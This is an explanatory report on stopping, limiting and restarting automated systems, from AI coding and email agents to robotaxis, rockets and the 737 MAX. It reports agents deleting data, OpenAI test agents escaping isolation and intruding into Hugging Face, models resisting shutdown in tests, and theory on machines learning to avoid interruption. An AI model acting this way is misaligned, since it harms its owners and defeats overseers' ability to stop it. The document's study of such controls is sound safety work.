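Backups are the last resort, and they need to be out of the agent's reach. In October 2026 a Swedish production company lost the finished edit of a season of the television show *The Challenge*, and its backup failed too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that a newspaper's unnamed sources blamed an AI agent with access to the server. The broadcaster investigated and blamed "the human factor". Because the cause is disputed, the loss is not good evidence about agents, but it does show why a working backup matters. The raw footage survived, but Digital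 Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the season had to be edited again from the beginning, which moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

### Confirmation that the agent cannot give

Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His examples include typing the volume's name, a text message and an email. Typing the name would not work, because an agent can do that too. Email would have failed in Yue's case, since her agent controlled the inbox. The confirmation has to arrive somewhere the agent cannot access, such as an app on a separate phone.

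The database tools company Prisma describes another approach in *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*. Since version 6.15, its software has refused the most destructive commands from an agent until a human consents. This works only if the software recognises that the command comes from an agent. Prisma considers the safeguard insufficient and argues for systems in which nobody can start the catastrophic action.

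The person approving a command also needs to see what it will do. An agent might describe a command as "remove unused test storage" when the storage holds live data. The approval request should therefore come from the computer that will run the command and include the information that computer has about the target. OpenClaw's update fixed a related flaw, in which the text shown for approval could omit part of the command.

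Too many confirmation requests would be ineffective, as Citigroup's 711 warnings were, so it is better to require confirmation only for the few actions that nobody can undo.

### Spending and rate limits

The counterpart of a pre-trade control is a cap on an agent's spending or on the number of actions it can take. Suppose an agent trashes 100 emails a minute and its owner takes five minutes to reach the computer. She loses 500 emails without a cap, but only 20 with a rate limit of 20 an hour. A rate limit would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent did the damage with a single command.

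The mail service or payment provider should apply the cap, and should apply it to the whole task. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* shows why. By default, an OpenClaw agent can have five sub-agents active at once, each of those can have five more, and so on to a depth of five. In principle this allows:

**5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents**

A spending limit of $10 per agent would then permit a total of about $39,000. The computer would probably run out of capacity first, but a single budget shared by all the agents would cap the total however many there were.

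### Revoking credentials

Cancelling an agent's token works even if the agent ignores every message, because the services it uses will reject its next command.

The owner has to know which tokens to cancel. At PocketOS, cancelling the credentials that Crane had knowingly given the agent would have left the forgotten token working. Cancelling a shared token stops every program that uses it, which makes people hesitate, so each agent should have its own. Some services check a token only when they issue it, so a cancelled token keeps working until it expires. Tokens that last minutes instead of months shorten this delay.

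Like a trading firm's off switch, revocation can't recall a command that another company's computer has already accepted.

### Stopping copies and subtasks

OpenClaw's documentation is unusually specific about what its stop command cancels. "/stop" cancels the agent's current work, clears its queue and cancels its active sub-agents, along with any sub-agents they have started. It does not end commands that an agent deliberately started in the background. If the main agent finishes or runs out of time without a stop command, its sub-agents keep running.

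When the host program is shut down and restarted, unfinished sub-agents can resume where they left off unless someone had explicitly stopped them. This is useful after a power cut, but dangerous if the owner shut the program down in an emergency. Under these rules, an owner who shuts down the host program, as Yue in effect did, should also send a stop command before letting the agent run again.

If a cancellation fails to stop every sub-agent, the software reports an error with the number it stopped and the number it failed to stop. Any design should copy this feature, because an owner who sees only "stopped" has no reason to look for sub-agents that are still running.

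Such a command does not reach agents whose owner is unaware that they are active, such as the OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Perez, OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their own message board and reached the open internet.

Hugging Face detected and blocked the intrusion without knowing where it came from. This protected its own computers, but Hugging Face could not halt the agents responsible, which might have turned to another target. Only OpenAI could halt them, and it did not trace the intrusion to its own agents until four days later.

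### Learning without avoiding interruption

All these limits restrain an agent from the outside. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, so researchers have also asked how to build a system with no reason to resist. Two theoretical results give partial answers.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) is about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to estimate how much reward each action leads to. A person interrupts the system by temporarily replacing its actions with others. The system may learn to avoid interruptions if they lower its reward, or to seek them if they raise it.

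Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it. Two standard learning methods differ on this point because they estimate the value of an action differently:

**Q-learning: reward now + value of the best next action**

**Sarsa: reward now + value of the next action actually taken**

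(Both normally give later rewards slightly less weight, but this example ignores that.) Suppose a warehouse robot can either sort parcels indoors for a reward of 6 or fetch a crate from outside for a reward of 10. On half of its trips outside, a person makes it turn back, and it earns nothing.

| Method | Value of going outside | Value of staying in | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10, the value of fetching the crate | 6 | Go outside |
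| Sarsa | 5, the average of 10 and 0 | 6 | Stay in, where nobody interrupts it |

Q-learning ignores the forced return because turning back was not the best action available. Sarsa counts it, so the robot learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong also show how to fix Sarsa by having it use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

The proof assumes that the system faces a finite number of situations, can tell them apart, and keeps returning to each one and trying every action in it. People must also leave the system alone often enough for it to learn. If they interrupted every trip, the robot would never discover that fetching a crate earns 10. The chance of an interruption may rise towards certainty, but only slowly.

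These assumptions fit a warehouse robot much better than an agent built on a language model, which rarely meets the same situation twice. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so it does not rule out resistance early in training. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues showed in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that when several robots are learning, interrupting one changes what the others experience, so the original definition does not directly apply.

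A less technical objection is that a system that disregards interruptions does not learn from them. If people stop a robot because rain damages it, but its rewards do not reflect the damage, it will keep going out in the rain and people will have to keep stopping it. Such a system also has no reason to protect its stop button and might break it by accident.

### The off-switch game

The second result concerns a machine that chooses whether to let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the machine's only goal is to benefit its owner, but that it is unsure what the owner wants. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the owner decide.

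Suppose an agent is considering deleting some old files. There is a 90 per cent chance that the owner wants them gone, in which case deleting them gains 10 points, and a 10 per cent chance that the owner needs them, in which case deleting them loses 50 points.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | Nothing happens | 0 |
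| Let the owner decide | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |

Letting the owner decide is best because the owner blocks the deletion if and only if it would do harm. If u is the action's value to the owner, acting at once is worth the average of u, while waiting is worth the average of u with every negative value replaced by zero. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both benefit and harm.

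This conclusion requires an owner who always decides correctly. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth:

**9 × (1 − e) − 5 × e = 9 − 14e**

Waiting is still better for the machine as long as the owner is wrong less than about 36 per cent of the time. But the incentive to defer comes from the machine's uncertainty, so it shrinks as that uncertainty falls. If the machine puts the probability that the owner wants the files gone at 99.9 per cent, acting at once is worth 9.94 and a perfect decision by the owner is worth 9.99. Waiting is then better only if the owner errs less than about once in 200 decisions.

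That is the main weakness, because a machine can be confident but wrong. A coding agent that is confident a volume holds only test data gains almost nothing by asking. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) describes cases in which a machine ignores a shutdown command because its designer made a mistake in specifying its beliefs or possible goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objects that once a machine has learned all it can from its owner, it no longer has any reason to defer, even if what it has learned is mistaken.

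The game also assumes that waiting does no harm and that the machine cannot influence the owner's decision. In the first example, deleting at once would be better if waiting lost more than 5 points. The largest assumption is that anyone can build a machine whose goal is its owner's benefit, and developers do not yet know how to guarantee this for a language model. The result is best read as an argument for keeping machines unsure of what people want, and it gives no reason to remove the outside limits.

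Perez reviewed about 130 sources and found real progress on systems that resist being stopped, but no robust solution.

### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, or a similar procedure, that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state".

The requirement does not apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the same dates. The obligations for the first group would otherwise have applied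 from 2 August 2026.

Article 14 would probably not have covered PocketOS's coding agent or Yue's email assistant, since neither use is on the list. High-risk systems already on the market when the obligations begin are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A company could therefore start selling a high-risk agent in November 2027 without the stop mechanism it would need if it first went on sale a month later.

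A safe state for software is also harder to define than a halt. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither. Within a single database, engineers solve this with transactions, which make a group of changes take effect together or not at all. No transaction covers a task spread over several companies, such as booking a new flight and then cancelling the old one, so the agent has to record what it has done and what remains. The Act leaves such details to technical standards, and delays in writing those standards were one reason for the postponement.

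## Testing the stop and deciding when to restart

The owner of a system can't know that its stop works without trying it. A command can go out correctly and still take too long to have any effect, so testing only the command isn't enough, even though it takes seconds and disturbs nobody.

### Starship's delayed destruction

Large rockets carry explosives to break them up if they leave their planned path, before they can reach a town. On 20 April 2023 SpaceX's Starship took off from the Texas coast on its first full flight, lost several engines and then its steering, and began to tumble. An automatic system issued the destruct command, and SpaceX later reported that all the detonators had fired as expected. But the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, according to an estimate by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive.

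The rocket was over the Gulf of Mexico and nobody was hurt. Musk said the explosives had taken far too long to rupture the tanks and that the company would fit a longer charge. The FAA, which licenses American launches, closed its investigation that September with 63 corrective actions, including more testing of the destruct system. On the second flight, in November, the destruct system triggered on the upper stage, which broke up.

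A stop test should measure the time from the start of the danger until the last harmful effect ends. The April stop would have passed a test that ended when the detonators fired. A trading firm's test should run until every exchange has confirmed every cancellation. California's rule on electronic boundaries gives a robotaxi company two minutes to redirect its fleet, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A test of that rule should record when the last car leaves the area as well as when the company sends the instruction.

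### Rehearsing the whole chain

A useful rehearsal begins with a fault that staff have to notice. A trading firm might feed duplicate orders into a full copy of its system without warning the staff on duty, then time each step of their response. If the organisers simply ask someone to press the stop button, they don't test whether staff can notice the fault and decide to stop, the steps that failed first in most of the accidents.

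Rehearsals should test the stop under heavy load, with a broken connection and with an expert absent. When Citigroup's mistaken basket of shares reached the market, the usual monitoring team was on leave. Waymo's system for confirming a car's choices could handle a few requests at once but not the surge during a power cut. Organisers should record the slowest stop as well as the average, because one slow stop can cause an accident.

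Tests can also be dangerous. The Airbus crew near Perpignan died while checking a protection that turned out not to work. Where a full stop is risky or expensive, engineers can test the parts often and the whole chain less often. In chemical plants, for example, operators partly close an emergency shutdown valve while the plant keeps running, which shows that the valve isn't stuck but not that it would shut tightly.

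How often to test depends on how often the stop breaks without anyone noticing. If each test finds every fault, and faults are rare and arrive at a steady rate, then on average a hidden fault has existed for half the interval between tests:

**chance that the stop is broken when needed ≈ faults per year × years between tests ÷ 2**

If a stop develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average and is tested once a year, it has about a 5 per cent chance of being broken when needed. Testing it monthly reduces that chance to about 0.4 per cent.

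The owner also has to repeat the tests after every change, including changes that seem unrelated to the stop. Knight Capital moved a counter and, by doing so, disabled the only thing that stopped Power Peg.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Starship's destruct system worked promptly once after its redesign, which is encouraging but proves little. If a stop fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claimed failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs enough tests that a stop with that failure rate would have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

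**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p**

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who has run 300 tests without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that the stop fails less than about once in 100 attempts. A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the same assurance by more than half.

| Failure rate to support | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
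|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the emergencies in which people will need the stop. Repeating the same test meets neither condition. Suppose a stop fails once in 10,000 attempts when the system is quiet, but half the time when the system is busy. The stop has a 97 per cent chance of passing 300 tests while the system is quiet. Five tests under heavy load would be far more useful, because the stop has only a 3 per cent chance of passing them all.

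Software makes the problem worse because a program given exactly the same inputs will usually do the same thing. Running a test 299 times with identical inputs therefore shows little more than running it once. Similarly, stopping 100 cars with one command sent through one server is closer to one test than to 100.

### Restarting as a separate decision

A person who stops a machine often has to act on suspicion, because waiting for proof would use up the time available. Once the machine is in a safe state, that deadline no longer applies, so whoever decides whether to restart it can demand much better evidence. But the pressure to restart grows with every day of lost income, and having no new accidents while the machine is stopped doesn't show that the fault is gone.

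Perez found no AI rule that fully sets out when a stopped system may resume. The staged return of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 did at least depend on evidence. The US government had justified its order by citing a demonstrated way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic restored access after training a filter that blocked this method, which is good evidence about that weakness but much weaker evidence about any others.

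### The 737 MAX: twenty months on the ground

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In an internal December 2018 analysis, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its roughly 45-year lifetime, or one every three years. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

| Date | What happened |
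|---|---|
| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, while the FAA tells other regulators that the aircraft is airworthy |
| 12 March 2019 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union ban it, but the FAA still sees no basis for a grounding |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada and then the United States ground it |
| June 2019 | FAA pilots find another fault during simulator tests |
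| 29 June to 1 July 2020 | FAA and Boeing crews carry out certification flights |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA lifts its order |
| 27 January 2021 | The European regulator approves the aircraft's return |

The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage pointed to similarities with the Lion Air flight. Other regulators had already grounded it on much less evidence, essentially two crashes of a new model within five months. They were right to, because if the crashes had turned out to be unrelated, a few days on the ground would have been expensive but reversible.

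The 737 MAX's return to service took much longer than Boeing expected, partly because the review covered more than the original fault. In tests in June 2019, FAA pilots simulated a failure inside the flight control computer and found that it could move the stabilizer in a way that took too long to correct. Boeing then had the aircraft's two flight control computers check each other. Previously, only one had been in control on any flight. Reviewing only the sensor that fed MCAS would probably not have revealed this problem.

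Under the November 2020 order, before returning to service each aircraft needed the redesigned flight control software, new display software that restored the missing sensor warning, rerouted stabilizer wiring, a test of its angle-of-attack sensors and a flight without passengers. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator. The FAA also approved each newly built MAX itself, a job it had previously shared with Boeing. European and Canadian regulators did their own reviews and let crews silence a false stick shaker.

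Test flights alone could not have shown that the aircraft was safe. By the rule of three, showing that fatal crashes occur no more than once per million flights takes about three million flights without one, and the FAA's certification flights lasted three days. The case for returning the aircraft to service had to rest mostly on understanding what had failed, limiting what the software could do, and deliberately creating faults in a simulator.

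That case covered only the hazards the regulators had examined, and two faults unrelated to MCAS later kept some MAX aircraft from flying. In April 2021 airlines took about 100 MAX aircraft out of service because a change in production had left electrical parts poorly grounded. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded that version until airlines had inspected each aircraft.

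### Waymo's return to the freeways

Waymo restarted much faster, and the problem came back. Its robotaxis began using freeways in November 2025, and from April 2026 some of them drove into lanes closed for roadworks. Waymo's filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes the events up to July (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the autumn incidents from a later filing, 26E086.

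| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix, and Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 cars |
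| 16 June | It begins to install new software |
| 25 June | It begins to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of all 4,488 of its cars |

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) counts November as Waymo's second freeway pause, a count that leaves out the April restrictions. The filing does not give the extent of those restrictions. After both April and May, Waymo decided the problem was solved well enough to continue, and more cars then entered closed lanes.

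The June software was meant to address the faults Waymo had identified by recognising roadworks better, giving them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowing the car when it might be in a work zone. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ability to help. These changes are sensible, but the filing contains no test results and no mention of outside approval for the restart. In the original version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo had promised only unspecified software improvements and additional procedures.

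Even a summer without incidents would have been weak evidence that the fix worked. The return began 14 weeks before 1 October, when the later recall's count begins. If no car had entered a closed lane in those weeks, the rule of three would have supported only a rate below 3 ÷ 14 per week, or about one incident every five weeks. The service also kept growing, and Waymo added freeway rides in Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

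In the best-known autumn incident, on 6 November, a highway patrol car in San Francisco was running a "traffic break", which Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes as officers weaving across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. A Waymo tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The June update had improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a work zone. This incident did not involve roadworks, which may be why the update did not help.

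### Conflicting dates and missing collisions

The sources disagree about several details. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return to freeways in July rather than on 25 June, though both could be right if Waymo brought rides back gradually. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California's DMV dates an incursion by three cars near Burlingame to 5 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes the three entries as happening on separate occasions. The three incidents that the recall documents date to 9 November may be the same ones under a different date, or three others.

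Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents, but that is too few incidents to show that the risk is low. Even if nearly one in four such entries ended in a collision, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 11. Entries into the same closure on the same night also provide less evidence than entries into different closures. Road workers were most at risk, and they had good reason to believe that their lane was free of traffic.

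Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes Waymo as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They were rare compared with the half a million trips its cars make each week, but most trips never come near a closed freeway lane. The number of closures the cars met would be a much better comparison. Without that number, nobody outside the company can work out how often the software mishandles a closure.

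### A fix installed is not a fix that works

Waymo had a similar problem with school buses, which drivers must not pass while their red lights are flashing. In late 2025 the company said it had repaired the affected cars by 17 November. A school district in Austin issued its 20th citation after the repair, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

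Recall records track how many cars have received a repair. This is the right measure when a mechanic replaces a defective bolt, but it can be misleading for driving software. An update can be installed in every car, and the software can still make the same mistake in a slightly different situation.

As a temporary remedy for the closed lanes, Waymo has removed the cars' ability to take freeways, which does not depend on better recognition. Withholding a password from an AI agent works the same way. The cars still run on city streets, so this is a partial stop aimed at the roads where the fault is dangerous. When Rivers wrote on 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

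This time Waymo cannot decide alone when to restart, at least in California. CBS News reports that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The agency has given no timetable, which is sensible because a deadline would add to the already considerable pressure on Waymo. Koopman, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), points out that airport trips are a large part of the business and depend on freeways.

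Suppose the DMV wanted 95 per cent confidence that a car would wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000. Waymo's cars would have to handle about 3,000 different closures without a mistake, and repeat passes by the same closure would not count. If its test cars, with specialists at the wheel, met 50 new closures a night, that would take 60 nights. Simulation could add many more cases if Waymo first checked that its simulator reproduces the failures of April, May and the autumn.

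### What the overall crash record can settle

Waymo's general record is very good. Over 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026, Waymo counts 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, did its own comparison over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, it found 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives a reduction of 81 per cent for injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

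Neither comparison helps much in judging the freeway restart. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Waymo's cars did not carry passengers on them during the period the Institute studied. Both comparisons also count crashes, so a car that speeds through a work zone without hitting anyone does not appear in them.

The record supports letting Waymo's cars continue on city streets while they stay off the freeways. Taking the whole fleet off the road would have sent many passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often on those streets. The same argument might apply to freeways if Waymo's cars are safer there too, but freeway data is needed to establish that.

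### A checklist for judging a restart

Apollo Go's robotaxis returned to some of Wuhan's streets before Baidu had published a cause, so outsiders had no way to judge whether the restart was safe. Anyone deciding whether to approve a restart or ride in a restarted vehicle can ask the responsible company or authority these questions.

| Question | Weak answer | Stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the failure? | "A system failure" | A cause that engineers can reproduce, with a list of other situations it could affect |
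| Does the fix work? | Every unit has the update | The new version handles varied cases that the old one got wrong |
| How strong are the tests? | No failures so far | The number of independent tests, and the failure rate they support |
| Does the stop still work? | The command goes out | A measured time until the last effect ended, on the version about to restart |
| Could the old fault return with the restart? | The system has restarted cleanly | Staff have checked for live orders, unfinished tasks and stored records, like the one that misled the New York Stock Exchange's computers |
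| Who decides? | The team losing money from the stop | Someone with access to the data and no stake in an early return |
| How much restarts at once? | Everything | A small part first, with each expansion dependent on results |
| What would stop it again? | Managers will use their judgement | A limit set in advance, and a named person who must act when the system reaches it |
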